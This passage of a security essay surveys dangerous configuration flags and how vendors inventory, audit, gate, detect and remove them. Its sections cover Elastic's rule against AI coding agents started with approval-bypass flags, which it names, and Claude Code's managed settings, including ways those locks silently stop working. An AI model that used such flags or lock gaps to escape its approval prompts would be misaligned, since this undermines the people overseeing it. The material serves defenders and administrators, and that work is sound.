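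The Host header is a poor substitute because an attacker can influence it. In a DNS rebinding attack, a malicious website changes the network address behind its domain name to that of a private server, so a visitor's browser connects to that server under the website's name. The origin and the Host header then match, even though the request came from the attacker's page.

The entry below draws on OpenClaw's network documentation and on its catalogue of audit findings, OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*.

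| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protection affected | The check on which websites may use the control panel, which defends against DNS rebinding |
| Default | Off |
| Accepted values | `true` turns the fallback on |
| Who can set it | Anyone who can edit the Gateway's configuration file |
| Interactions | More dangerous if other machines can reach the Gateway, or if a proxy passes on host names that it hasn't checked |
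| Safer alternative | Set `gateway.publicOrigin`, or list the permitted sites in `gateway.controlUi.allowedOrigins` without using `*`, which permits all of them |
| Owner | None published |
| Removal date | None published |

An operator who turns this flag on can use the last two fields to record who in their organisation approved the exception and when they will turn the flag off.

### Building the inventory from code

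Developers can make a program produce its own inventory by declaring every flag in one typed schema. This is a central list that gives each flag a name, a type and a default, and the rest of the program reads flags only through it. In Python, the difference might look like this:

```
direct read      insecure = os.environ.get("ENGINE_INSECURE", "0")

schema           ENGINE_INSECURE    type: true/false    default: false
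read via schema  insecure = config.engine_insecure
```

The direct read returns the text `0`, which Python treats as true because it isn't empty, so a later line that tests `if insecure` would turn the protection off by default. The schema avoids this bug by converting the text to true or false once, for the whole program.

knuckles-team adopted this approach for agent-utilities, a toolkit for AI agents, after the code had accumulated about 96 flags under four prefixes. Its *Configuration Reference & Flag Audit* marks each flag to be kept, removed, or replaced with a value the program works out automatically. An automated test searches the code for direct reads of environment variables and fails if it finds one that isn't in a file of tolerated exceptions. The team listed the existing reads in that file so the test wouldn't fail immediately, then worked through them. One round of deletions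 cut the exceptions from 95 to 88.

The audit also found mistakes that can't be seen in any single line of code. The program read the batch size `KG_EMBED_BACKFILL_BATCH` in two places, with a default of 256 in one and 512 in the other. When the developers later counted the schema's fields automatically, they found 244 fields but only 242 environment variables, because two variables each set two fields.

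The parts of the inventory written by hand are less reliable. The introduction lists zero remaining direct reads and describes the exceptions file as empty, but a correction further down the page describes a direct read that is still there and still listed in that file. At most one of these accounts can be up to date. Developers can avoid such contradictions by generating the list from the schema for each release.

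Even a complete list can make the dangerous flags hard to find. The agent-utilities page lists one flag under "Safety overrides", and it permits searches of an entire database. `KG_ENGINE_INSECURE`, which turns off authentication for the database engine, is instead in a long table of ordinary deployment settings, between a secret key and a login requirement. If the schema had a required field for the protection each flag affects, the developers could sort the flags by that field.

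Software without a schema needs a search instead. A reviewer collects every name that the code looks up as an environment variable, configuration key or command-line option, then compares the result with the manual:

| In the code | In the manual | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | An undocumented flag, or a name that belongs to other software |
| No | Yes | A flag that developers have removed, or one that the search missed |
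| Yes | Yes | A documented flag, whose default and accepted values still need comparing |

Someone has to sort the first group by hand because it can include many names like the cloud-platform variables in the unofficial Claude Code list.

A search can also miss flags. Some programs assemble a name from pieces while running, so the full name never appears in the code. Others depend on libraries or helper programs with their own switches. For example, when someone sets `KG_ENGINE_INSECURE`, agent-utilities passes a differently named variable to the database engine, a separate program. Build-time options, like the undocumented one in NemoClaw (a package for running OpenClaw in a sandbox), may appear only in the scripts that assemble the software.

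### Ranking the settings

A reviewer with an inventory of several hundred settings has to decide which to examine first. Katz's University of Maryland dissertation, *Analytics of Configuration Management for System Administration* (2024), proposes a way to rank settings by their effect on security and performance. Katz argues that many breaches and slowdowns happen because administrators lack information about what settings do and how they interact.

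His method has four main steps:

1. Find the settings in the program's source code.
2. Map the paths that the program can take, and reduce the map to the parts that settings control. This shows which settings are critical and which depend on each other.
3. Work out how each setting affects security and performance.
4. Score each setting and convert the numbers into a rating that an administrator can read.

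The second step separates the choices that depend on configuration from those that depend on the data being processed, such as the contents of a web request. In the earlier certificate example, the map would have one path that runs the name check and another that skips it, and the value of `verify_name` would determine which path the program takes.

The scores cover eight categories. Four concern the program's behaviour: its use of the processor, memory and network connections, and how it sanitizes input (removes or rejects harmful content). The other four concern the setting itself, including whether it changes other settings and how hard it is to change later.

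Katz used the method to score three settings in the Apache web server and HAProxy, which distributes traffic among servers. Apache's `AllowOverride` determines whether files in a website's folders can override parts of the server's configuration. HAProxy's `maxconn` limits simultaneous connections, and `cpu-map` assigns work to processor cores.

He chose settings with known effects, so the result shows that the method can describe them. Testing whether it can find a danger that experts have overlooked would require settings nobody had assessed beforehand. The categories would also need additions before they could be used to rank most of the flags discussed here, since only one, input sanitizing, directly concerns a protection. A switch that disables authentication, for example, may hardly affect the processor or memory.

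### Warning names and audits

An operator without an inventory could search the configuration for warning words or run an audit command, and OpenClaw supports both. Its documentation of 25 October 2026 lists 16 keys whose names begin with "dangerously" and six conditions that its audit reports as insecure or dangerous flags. Only the Host header key is on both lists.

The other five audited conditions have less alarming names, such as `permissionMode=approve-all` in a plugin's settings and `workspaceOnly=false` for a tool that edits files. A search for "dangerously" would miss both. It would also miss `OPENCLAW_ALLOW_INSECURE_PRIVATE_WS`, a break-glass switch that allows unencrypted connections to certain private servers, because it exists only as an environment variable. The search would, however, find `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth`, which has no effect.

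From these two lists, the audit seems to ignore 15 of the 16 keys. But the six conditions all belong to a single check, and the full catalogue describes more than 100. A copy from 24 November 2026 covers most of the "dangerously" keys in some way:

| What the key permits | Keys | What the audit reports |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back on the Host header | 1 | The key itself, under two checks |
| Recognising chat users by name | 8 | The key itself, for information only |
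| Sandbox access to folders outside the usual area | 1 | A critical finding if the folder is a blocked system or credential path |
| A sandbox joining another container's namespace | 1 | A critical finding if the sandbox's network setting does this |
| Browser access to private networks | 1 | A warning if OpenClaw controls a remote browser on a private host |
| Using reserved paths in a sandbox, private networks for Telegram, or an inherited web address for Synology Chat | 3 | No check that names the key |
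| Skipping device authentication | 1 | Nothing, because the key is inert |

The eight keys for chat users have frightening names, but the audit reports their use at its lowest severity level. They let OpenClaw match people against a list of approved senders by labels that can change or be shared, so a stranger might be able to pass as someone on the list. `tools.exec.security="full"` sounds like a safeguard, but it can produce a critical finding because it loosens the limits on running commands.

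The audit checks settings related to the three sandbox and browser keys in the middle of the table, but not the keys themselves. If an operator permits outside folders and then adds one containing private documents, the audit might report nothing, because the check covers only system paths, credentials and the socket that controls Docker.

The audit may still cover the three keys that no check names, because OpenClaw's developers describe the catalogue as "not exhaustive" and the code for each chat service can add its own warnings. OpenClaw's *Security* says that "one command tells you if you have drifted" from the defaults. An operator can't confirm this from the catalogue, and would have to turn on each key on a test machine and run the audit. OpenClaw's developers could automate this test so that it fails when a new dangerous key produces no finding.

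The checks also change over time. The 7 June 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* included a critical finding for disabled device authentication. By November the developers had removed it, which makes sense because the key no longer worked. Someone comparing audit reports from before and after the removal would need to know this to avoid mistaking the missing finding for a safer configuration.

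### Detecting a flag in use

OpenClaw's audit reads configuration, so it helps only if someone runs it. Elastic, which makes search and security software, has a rule that looks for people using a dangerous flag. The rule, *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, covers the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenCode.

Elastic's monitoring software records the programs that start on a Linux, macOS or Windows machine and their command lines. Every five minutes, the rule searches the last nine minutes of records for any of these agents started with a flag that bypasses approval prompts. The four-minute overlap helps it catch records that arrive late. Each match produces a medium-severity alert, up to 100 per search.

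The rule lists flags separately for each agent because the flag names have little in common. Claude Code and OpenCode use `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, Copilot has `--allow-all`, and Gemini accepts the short form `-y`. Many unrelated programs also accept `-y`, so the rule has to check the program's name too.

Elastic says, without giving figures, that people frequently misuse these modes on developers' internet-connected computers, although the modes are meant for isolated sandboxes. An alert may not indicate an attack, since a company may have approved the flag for automated jobs in a sandbox without outbound network access. Elastic suggests making exceptions for particular machines or groups of users in these cases.

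For other alerts, Elastic advises analysts to check what the agent started and whether it tried to reach credentials or send data out. They should then remove the flag from scripts and shell profiles and replace any passwords or keys that the agent could have read.

The rule's main weakness is that it checks only the command line. If someone turns on a bypass in a settings file, the agent starts with an ordinary command and the rule doesn't match. Elastic tells analysts to look for recent changes to Claude Code's and Codex's settings files, but as part of investigating an existing alert. An administrator who wants to prevent the bypass needs managed settings or another control that blocks it.

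### Whether a public list helps attackers

Anyone can also use Elastic's rule as a list of ways to run five agents without approval prompts. Some vendors may prefer to leave such switches out of the manual for this reason. Hardening guides, which tell customers how to make a product safer than it is by default, can carry a similar risk. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published in October 2023 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from other countries, says these guides can be "a roadmap for adversaries" who want to exploit insecure features.

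However, attackers can find switches without the manual by reading the source code of open-source programs and searching the files of most others for switch names. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public list of common weaknesses in hardware and software. One entry, *CWE-1242*, describes a device whose manufacturer has left undocumented features in the startup code for its engineers to analyse faults. Attackers copy the code off the device, work out how it functions and find the features, which let them read and change the device's memory.

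The example is hypothetical, but similar cases exist. GCVE's *Inclusion of Undocumented Features or Chicken Bits* lists 30 vulnerabilities in the same category. One was an undocumented feature in the firmware of the UD-LT2 device that let a remote attacker disable a firewall. The list can't show how often secrecy works, because it includes only features that somebody found.

Keeping a switch out of the manual may delay some attackers, but it also hinders every defender. An attacker can succeed with one flag in one product, while a company's security staff have to check every product the company uses and have much less time to study each one. They can't search for a flag they have never heard of, or write a detection rule for it.

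The objection is stronger when knowing about a switch is enough to use it. Most of the flags discussed here work only for someone who can already edit a file or start the program, so publishing their names gives an outsider little new power. But a remote attacker could turn off the UD-LT2's firewall. A switch like that is a vulnerability, and the vendor should fix it before describing it in detail. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly lets manufacturers, in justified cases, delay publishing information about a vulnerability they have fixed until users have had a chance to install the update.

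### What governments and MITRE ask of vendors

CISA wants vendors to replace hardening guides with "loosening guides". The vendor ships the product in its safe state, and the guide explains the changes a customer might make and the risk of each one. The entry for OpenClaw's Host-header key could go into such a guide almost unchanged. CISA wants security practitioners to write these guides in plain language and the customer's senior executives to decide which risks to take.

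CISA also says that ideally "a setting should not exist", because each one burdens the user. If a product needs a setting, the default should protect against common threats. CISA applies this guidance to AI software too, but it isn't a regulation, so vendors can ignore it.

MITRE's advice on "chicken bits" is also voluntary. Engineers use these undocumented switches to isolate faults in a device, but they can also disable security features. MITRE strongly discourages manufacturers from including them in released products and says any that remain should be off in production devices. It also advises manufacturers to document every interface and to protect features not meant for public use with cryptographic authorization instead of relying on secrecy. Intel employees submitted the original entry in 2020. MITRE still classifies it under hardware, although its parent category, which covers hidden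 functionality, is more general.

The Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The rules on default configuration and user information apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. After companies asked what counts as a substantial modification, the Commission addressed the question in guidance (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*, July 2026).

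Under the Act, products must have "a secure by default configuration" where this applies under the manufacturer's risk assessment, and users must be able to reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Products must also protect their configuration against changes that the user hasn't authorised. This could matter a great deal for software in which an AI model can edit settings files.

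The user information must cover the product's security properties, the steps needed for secure use, and how changes to the product can affect data security. It must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. The text on EUR-Lex doesn't require a list of security-relevant flags. A flag that people are known to misuse, such as one that disables certificate checks, seems to fall under the requirement to describe risks, but courts and regulators haven't yet settled how much detail a manufacturer must give.

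The Act does require documentation for the switch that turns off automatic security updates. Where such updates are applicable, the product must install them by default and let users opt out, and the instructions must explain how to opt out.

Many of the programs with these flags are open source, which can change who has to comply. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a company that places open-source software on the market commercially may have the full duties of a manufacturer. An organisation that only supports the software's development can qualify as a "steward". Stewards have lighter duties, such as documenting a cybersecurity policy, and are exempt from the Act's fines.

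## Limiting who can turn a protection off

Each kind of gate stops only some attackers, so an operator has to choose one with a particular attacker in mind. A gate that keeps out a stranger on the internet, for example, may not stop a program already running on the machine.

### Requiring an administrator's permission

A program can reserve a decision for administrators by reading it from a place that ordinary users can't write to. Claude Code's managed settings usually work this way. To stop people from bypassing approval prompts, an administrator can deploy this:

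```
{
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic, the key works in any settings file but is most useful in managed settings. A user who put it in their own file could later delete it.

Even with this lock, users can keep adding rules that allow particular actions, until few prompts remain. A second managed key, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user files, project files and the command line.

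Administrators can deliver managed settings in four ways:

| Where the policy is | Who can change it | When Claude Code reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web console, or a gateway the company runs | Whoever administers the console or gateway | At startup, then every hour |
| The operating system's own policy store, usually filled by device-management software | Administrators of the machine | At startup, then every 30 minutes |
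| A file in a system directory | Administrators of the machine | At startup and whenever the file changes |
| The user's own part of the Windows registry | The user | At startup, then every 30 minutes, but only if no other source supplies a policy |

A lock in the console, the policy store or a system file stops a user without administrator rights from turning a protection off, and it stops a script from doing so by starting Claude Code with the bypass flag. It doesn't stop an administrator of the machine from editing a policy stored there. It also applies only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid it by calling the same model from another tool.

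Some sessions never receive the policy. A policy file on a laptop doesn't apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code skips the console's policy if `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points to another service. A company that relies on the console alone can cover those redirected sessions by putting the same policy on each device.

Two managed policies can also interfere with each other. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy key and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose a security team locks bypass mode in a file on every machine, and another team later uses the console to choose a default model. The console outranks the file, and the bypass lock isn't among the exceptions that Anthropic lists, so the lock would stop working. Claude Code shows no warning, although its `/status` command has shown which sources were skipped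 since version 2.1.242. Since that version, administrators can also set Claude Code to merge the sources, and locks then take the strictest value.

A typo can also remove a lock, because Claude Code ignores most managed values it can't interpret. A few keys fail closed instead. For example, if the value restricting which organisation's accounts may log in is invalid, nobody can log in until an administrator corrects it. The bypass lock isn't on Anthropic's list of keys that fail closed. The minimum-version setting deliberately fails open, so that a bad policy can't stop Claude Code from starting on every machine in the company.

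### When scopes disagree

Suppose an agent runtime has four levels of strictness for shell commands:

| Level | What the agent runtime does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Runs every command without asking |
| 1 | Asks before commands that use the network |
| 2 | Asks before every command |
| 3 | Refuses every command |

The company's managed settings contain a minimum of 1, a user has chosen 2, and a project's file contains 0.

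If the highest-precedence scope wins, Claude Code's order gives an effective level of 1, because managed settings come first. The project's setting can't loosen the limit, but the user loses the stricter level they chose. Git's order would give 0, the project's level, which is below the company's minimum.

The alternative is to let lower scopes tighten a limit but never loosen it. The effective value is then the highest of the three:

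```
effective level = max(managed, user, project)
                = max(1, 2, 0)
                = 2
```

A scope that sets nothing counts as 0. The table compares this rule with Claude Code's order of precedence, in which a project's file outranks the user's general file:

| Managed | User | Project | Highest-precedence scope wins | Lower scopes can only tighten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
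| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Not set | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A maximum is never lower than any of its inputs, so an administrator who sets 1 knows the level is at least 1 on every machine that receives the policy, without reading anyone else's file. A malicious project file can't lower the level either. It could set the level to 3 and stop the agent from running commands, but the user would notice immediately.

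The built-in default needs some care. If the default is 2 and the program takes the maximum of only the values people have set, an administrator who adds a minimum of 1 lowers the level from 2 to 1 for everyone who hasn't chosen one. If the default always counts, nobody can ever choose 0 or 1. One solution is to treat the default as the user's value until the user picks another:

```
effective level = max(managed, user's choice or else the default, project)
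```

If the minimum is 1 and the default is 2, a user who doesn't choose a value gets 2, and a user who chooses 0 gets 1. A project can raise either result but not lower it.

Claude Code mostly follows precedence, but Anthropic lists eleven keys for which a stricter value from a lower scope can override a managed one. One of these keys only caps how much effort the model spends. `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which restricts the files Claude can read, comes close to the full rule because the restriction is on if any scope sets it to `true`.

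Other settings follow the rule only in part. `crossSessionInbound` controls messages from other Claude Code sessions and has three levels, `accept`, `hold` and `refuse`. Either of the two settings files inside a project can make the level stricter than the managed one, and Claude Code ignores attempts to loosen it. A user's general settings file can't make the managed level stricter, so someone who sets `refuse` there would still get `accept` if that is the managed level.

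Claude Code also treats tightening and loosening differently when someone first opens a project. Rules in a shared project file that deny an action or require a prompt apply immediately, but rules that allow an action apply only after the user has said they trust the folder.

### What the stricter rule costs

Some projects have a good reason to loosen a limit. Suppose one project runs its tests overnight in a disposable container with no network connection and no credentials. The tests start hundreds of commands, and nobody is awake to approve them. Level 0 would be reasonable here, but the project's own 0 has no effect. Two other people have to act first:

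```
at the start                          max(1, 2, 0) = 2
after the user lowers their level     max(1, 0, 0) = 1
after the administrator does too      max(0, 0, 0) = 0
```

The user's change affects all of their projects and the administrator's affects everyone in the company, so an exception meant for one container removes the minimum everywhere. Managed-first precedence has a similar problem, but the administrator could fix it without the user's help by removing the managed value, because the project's file outranks the user's.

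It would be safer for the administrator to lower the minimum for that project only. The program then needs to recognise the project by something other projects can't copy. A name in the project's own file isn't enough, since anyone could write the same name. The company could instead run the tests on a dedicated machine and give that machine a looser policy.

In Claude Code, administrators can deploy a different policy file or device profile to each group of machines, and a company's own gateway can send different policies to different groups of people. Anthropic's console can't yet limit a policy to a specific group.

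If exceptions take too long to get, people may move the work to a tool the policy doesn't cover. The stricter rule therefore suits settings where wrongly loosening the protection would do more harm than blocking a job.

### Requiring an action on the machine itself

Companies often manage many machines from one server, so anyone who takes over the server could control them all. A program can limit this risk by accepting certain settings only from the machine it runs on.

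One example is the Falcon LogScale Collector, which gathers logs from a company's machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Full (full)*, a central server controls what the collector gathers in "full" mode and where it sends the data. `cmd` sources collect the output of a command. According to CrowdStrike's *Optional Flags*, a remote configuration can use these sources only if the local flag `allowRemoteCMD` is on, and it is off by default.

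An attacker who controls only the central server therefore can't run commands through the collector on a machine where the flag is off. The flag doesn't stop someone who can edit the local file, and it doesn't protect machines where it is already on. It also restricts only commands. The server still decides which logs the collector reads and where it sends them, so an attacker who controls the server might be able to steal the logs.

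Wazuh, a security monitoring system, has a similar gate on remote commands in the programs it installs on each machine. In the mailing-list thread *How to push wazuh_command.remote_commands=1 to agents from master node*, a user wanted to open the gate on many machines from the central server. The reply was that users can open it only on the monitored machines, because it limits what an attacker can do after compromising the server. If the server could open the gate, an attacker who controlled the server could remove that limit.

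If a group's machines are set to accept commands from their shared configuration file, anyone who can write to that file can run commands on all of them, according to Wazuh's *Security considerations*. Wazuh advises administrators to allow this only where they need it and to turn it off afterwards.

Opening a gate by hand on thousands of machines is slow, so a company will probably use deployment software to edit the local files. An attacker who takes over the deployment software can then open the gate, but one who takes over only the monitoring server still can't.

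Central staff also need to know where people have used local switches. CrowdStrike's *Falcon LogScale Collector 1.11.5 GA (2026-06-17)* (2026) made database connections secure by default and added a flag, `allowInsecureDatabase`, for older databases that don't support encryption. Turning this flag on produces warnings and makes the machine easy to find in the central overview.

OpenClaw similarly limits who can turn on `OPENCLAW_ALLOW_INSECURE_PRIVATE_WS`, its break-glass switch for unencrypted connections. It reads the switch only from the client's startup environment, so someone who can edit only the configuration file can't turn it on. Someone who controls how the client starts, for example by editing the user's shell profile, still can.

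The switch also permits less than its name suggests. The client already allows unencrypted connections to the same machine, private network addresses and some local names. The switch only adds other names on a trusted private network.

An environment variable is a poor way to limit who can turn a protection off if a configuration file can set it, as Claude Code's settings files can. Because a stranger's repository can include a shared settings file, Claude Code ignores most of the variables in that file until the user trusts the folder, and almost always ignores those that control where telemetry goes.

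### Narrowing what a switch can affect

Google restricted Chrome's remote debugging switch without removing it. The switch lets another program control the browser, which developers need for testing, but a thief can also use it to copy the cookies that keep people signed in to websites.

Google introduced stronger encryption for cookies in 2024, and account hijacking through stolen cookies fell substantially. *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) reports that attackers then used remote debugging more. Since Chrome 136, the browser has ignored `--remote-debugging-port` and `--remote-debugging-pipe` for the default data directory, where Chrome keeps a person's ordinary profile. To use either switch, a developer must also set `--user-data-dir` to a different directory.

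The other directory uses a different encryption key, so an attacker who copies the ordinary profile there should not be able to read its cookies. The restriction applies on Windows, Linux and macOS, according to Google's release notes for businesses.

The change stops malware that can start Chrome with extra options but can do little else. It also inconveniences developers. JetBrains' *Javascript Debugger* explains why debugging opens a Chrome window without the user's extensions, and suggests keeping a separate directory with the preferred setup. If developers sign in to their real accounts there, the debugging switches can expose those accounts again.

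An attacker who can already run code on a Windows machine may be able to reach a live browser session by manipulating Chrome's running process, according to The Hacker News' *Chrome DevTools Technique Enables Authenticated Session Hijacking in Live Windows Browsers*. Users can also now grant access on purpose, according to BestHub's *How Chrome 146’s New MCP Feature Disrupts AI Browser Automation*, by turning on a toggle in the browser that lets an AI agent control their signed-in session. If that account is right, the default profile is still open to debugging, but somebody has to enable it in the browser instead of with a command-line option.

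### Requiring a special build

Developers can also leave a switch out of the ordinary version of a program and provide a separate build for people who need it. Chrome for Testing, a build for automated tests, still allows remote debugging of its default directory. Google used the same approach for two switches that affect extensions. *PSA*, the announcement, directs developers who still need them to Chrome for Testing or Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Chrome 139 has a narrower switch for those who only want to debug an extension's own pages.

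This stops an attacker who can start the victim's ordinary browser but can't install another one. An attacker who installed the test build still wouldn't find the victim's cookies in a fresh copy.

Electron, a framework for making desktop programs with web technology, lets each developer make this choice for their own program. An Electron program contains "fuses", which are bits in the program file that the developer sets while packaging it. These five affect what code the program will run or trust:

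| Fuse | Default | Effect when enabled |
|---|---|---|
| `runAsNode` | Enabled | An environment variable can make the program run as a general-purpose JavaScript runtime |
| `nodeOptions` | Enabled | Environment variables can change the runtime's options and add trusted certificate authorities |
| `nodeCliInspect` | Enabled | Command-line options can attach a debugger |
| `embeddedAsarIntegrityValidation` | Disabled | On macOS and Windows, the program checks its packaged code for changes |
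| `onlyLoadAppFromAsar` | Disabled | The program loads its code only from that package |

The developer sets Electron's fuses before signing the program. Changing one later invalidates the signature, and Electron relies on the operating system to detect this, for example through Gatekeeper on macOS or AppLocker on Windows. The fuses stop an attacker who can set an environment variable or add a command-line option but can't replace the signed program. They are much weaker on a machine that doesn't enforce signatures, and they can't stop an attacker who persuades the user to run a different program.

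All five fuses default to the permissive setting, so a developer who leaves them alone gets none of this protection. Electron says most programs can safely disable `nodeOptions` and `nodeCliInspect` and enable the integrity check. Disabling `runAsNode` takes more work because one common way of starting a helper process depends on it. In an earlier edition of the page, Electron estimated that 99% of apps didn't use the environment variable that fuse controls.

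The last two fuses in the table need to be on together. With only the integrity check on, the program can still look for its code in an ordinary folder outside the package. According to Electron, enabling both makes it impossible to load unchecked code. The check compares the code with stored hashes, which are short values calculated from the code's contents. An attacker who changes the code might therefore try to change the hashes too. electron-builder's *adding electron fuses* explains that, on macOS from Electron 41 onwards, the packaging tool adds a digest of the hashes to prevent this.

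Electron provides a command that reads the fuses of any installed Electron program, so a company can inspect them before approving the program. Fuses make poor break-glass switches, because an operator in an emergency would have to wait for the developer to release another build.

### Requiring a restart or a person at the device

OpenClaw's Gateway must restart before it changes its authentication method, although a new password can take effect without a restart. An attacker who can edit the configuration file but can't restart the Gateway therefore has to wait to change the method, and the Gateway repeats its startup checks when it restarts. The attacker may still succeed, because updates and power cuts eventually restart most servers.

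Anthropic says Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including changes to permissions, to the running session without such a delay. The `ConfigChange` hook runs when Claude Code detects a change to one of these files, so an administrator could use it to record edits.

A stronger gate requires somebody to be at the device. For example, a router might disable its firewall only while someone holds down a button on the case. As long as software can't imitate the button, this stops remote attackers, even those with the administrator's password. It doesn't stop a thief, a dishonest technician, or an employee who believes a caller claiming to be from technical support. It is also impractical for a server in a distant data centre.

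### Adding an expiry time

People often disable a protection for an hour and forget to turn it back on. An expiry time can restore it automatically:

```
verification_off_until = 2026-12-01 18:00 UTC

if the current time is before verification_off_until:
    skip the certificate check
else:
    check the certificate
```

The program needs to compare the times whenever it opens a connection. If it does so only at startup, a server that runs for months will keep the exception that whole time. If the date is missing or unreadable, the program should fail closed by checking the certificate.

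An expiry time on a flag that turns off a protection stops attackers who arrive after the deadline, but not those who are already there while the protection is off or who can change the expiry date or the machine's clock.

Claude Code's `--settings` option has a looser limit of this kind. Its values last for only one session, but people can leave a session open for weeks.

### If the attacker is already an administrator

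An administrator on the same machine can generally defeat a local gate by rewriting the policy file, replacing the program or changing the clock. Anthropic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can edit managed settings stored on the machine. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) calls managed policy the only layer of control that a user can't unset, but this is true only for users without administrator rights.

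Many attackers don't have administrator rights. Malware that arrives in a download often runs with the rights of the person who opened it, and an agent's commands normally run with the rights of whoever started the agent. If only administrators can write to the policy file, the malware or agent would need a password or another vulnerability to change it. Anthropic says that policies stored on managed devices give stronger guarantees because the operating system can protect the file from the user. A company loses much of this benefit if its developers routinely work from administrator accounts.

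An attacker may also have administrator rights on a machine other than the one where the flag is set. Full control of a LogScale server doesn't include the right to edit the local file that sets `allowRemoteCMD` on each computer that sends it logs, so the flag still helps protect those computers.

Gates also prevent mistakes such as the sloppily disabled certificate checks that Stenberg found, even when the people making them could easily bypass the gates. A developer who copies a command from a forum probably won't edit a system policy to make the command work, and might ask why the policy exists.

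A gate can still make a deliberate attack by an administrator take more work and leave evidence. Device-management software can restore an altered policy on a schedule. If someone edits Claude Code's local copy of a policy set in the console, the edit lasts only until the next successful download. Attackers who can no longer use Chrome's debugging switches on the default profile may have to tamper with a running process instead. The Hacker News describes system records that can help defenders detect this tampering.

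None of this will stop a determined administrator with enough time. If an operator needs a protection to hold even against that administrator, another machine has to enforce it. For example, a database server can refuse unencrypted connections regardless of the client's settings, and a company firewall can block an address even if someone has disabled the sandbox on a laptop.

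## Removing a switch

A gate leaves a switch in place for anyone who can get past it. Removing the switch takes it away from everyone, including users who still have a good reason for it. Developers can limit the disruption by working in this order:

1. Measure how many people use the switch.
2. Find out why they need it.
3. Supply a narrower replacement.
4. Warn the people who still use the switch.
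5. Stop acting on its value.
6. Delete the code behind it.
7. Test the new version with old configurations.

Two removals are unusually well documented in public. Linux developers removed a way to turn off SELinux, the part of the Linux kernel that enforces rules about what each process may do. Google withdrew Chrome's `--load-extension` switch, which loads a browser extension from a folder when Chrome starts.

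### Measuring use and finding the reasons

The storage company in Xu and colleagues' study had weekly records of every customer's settings, but few developers do. The Linux developers looked instead at distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that most people install. According to the Linux kernel document */sys/fs/selinux/disable*, the kernel's default build settings already left the switch out, and Fedora was the only major distribution that supported it.

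Telemetry can undercount the use of security-relevant flags, because people who turn off a protection may also turn off reporting or work on an isolated machine. The count can also include attackers. Google's *PSA* of April 2025 gives abuse as the reason for removing `--load-extension`, which malware often used to get into the browser. Heavy use was therefore partly a reason to remove the flag, though Google published no figures for legitimate or malicious use.

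A usage count doesn't show why people need a switch. Dunk (2025), in *RFC*, asked extension developers how they used `--load-extension` and whether Chrome for Testing or Chromium would work instead. Some could use these alternatives, but a developer of Privacy Badger, a privacy extension, objected that the project had to test the browser its users had. Another developer's extension could slow down all of a customer's browsing, so that team wanted to measure performance in ordinary Chrome. A third found that Chrome for Testing blocked third-party cookies, and only months later discovered an option that turned off such experimental defaults.

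The developers added the SELinux switch because some bootloaders, the programs that start an operating system, made it difficult to pass options to the kernel. The switch was a kernel file that other software could use to disable SELinux shortly after the kernel started. According to Fedora's *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable* (2020), a library read `/etc/selinux/config` during startup and wrote `1` to the kernel's file if it found `SELINUX=disabled`.

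### Supplying a narrower replacement

The SELinux switch already had a replacement, the boot option `selinux=0`, which also disables SELinux completely but does so before the kernel finishes starting.

The timing matters because the kernel consults SELinux and its other security modules through "hooks", lists of functions that it calls before sensitive operations. A kernel built with the old switch had to keep those lists writable, even if the machine's owner never used the switch, so that software could remove SELinux's hooks later. An attacker who could already change kernel memory might then tamper with the lists. Without the switch, the kernel can make them read-only after startup. Moore (2023), in *selinux*, calls this hardening the real motivation for removing the switch.

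People who only want SELinux to stop blocking things while they investigate a fault don't need either option. They can use permissive mode, which records violations without preventing them. *F34 System-Wide Change*, bcotton's proposal for Fedora to remove the switch, noted that this mode would keep working.

Chrome users can still load an extension by hand from the browser's extensions page. Automated tools can load one in ordinary Chrome with a debugging command, but only if they start the browser with an extra option and connect through a pipe, a private channel between the browser and the program that launched it. Google also helped the testing tool Puppeteer adapt, according to Chrome for Developers' *What's happening in Chrome Extensions, June 2025* (2025).

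The pipe doesn't suit ArchiveBox, a program for archiving websites, because several of its processes control the same browser through a network port. In January 2026, ArchiveBox's maintainer asked Google to allow extension loading through the port if the browser used a separate profile directory. Dunk thought this unlikely, because such safeguards were less effective than removal and the change had been out for over six months. He suggested writing a relay program to pass commands to the pipe.

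The replacement for a dangerous switch can also be abused. According to catmullings, in *Deprecate --load-component-extension command line flag*, Chromium's developers added `--disable-extensions-except` as part of a plan to retire a more dangerous switch. Attackers abused the new switch too, and in June 2025 Google's *PSA* announced its removal from ordinary Chrome.

### Warning users

Before the Linux developers removed their switch, they made it annoying to use. Each attempt to use it printed two error messages and paused for 15 seconds, and the developers wrote in a code comment that using it would become "increasingly painful". The pause may get the attention of people who never read system messages, because their machines take longer to boot.

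Moore had heard of only one case of visible breakage in the several years of this process. It was on one person's test machine, and `selinux=0` fixed it. Others may have had unreported trouble, but the long warning period gave them many chances to report it.

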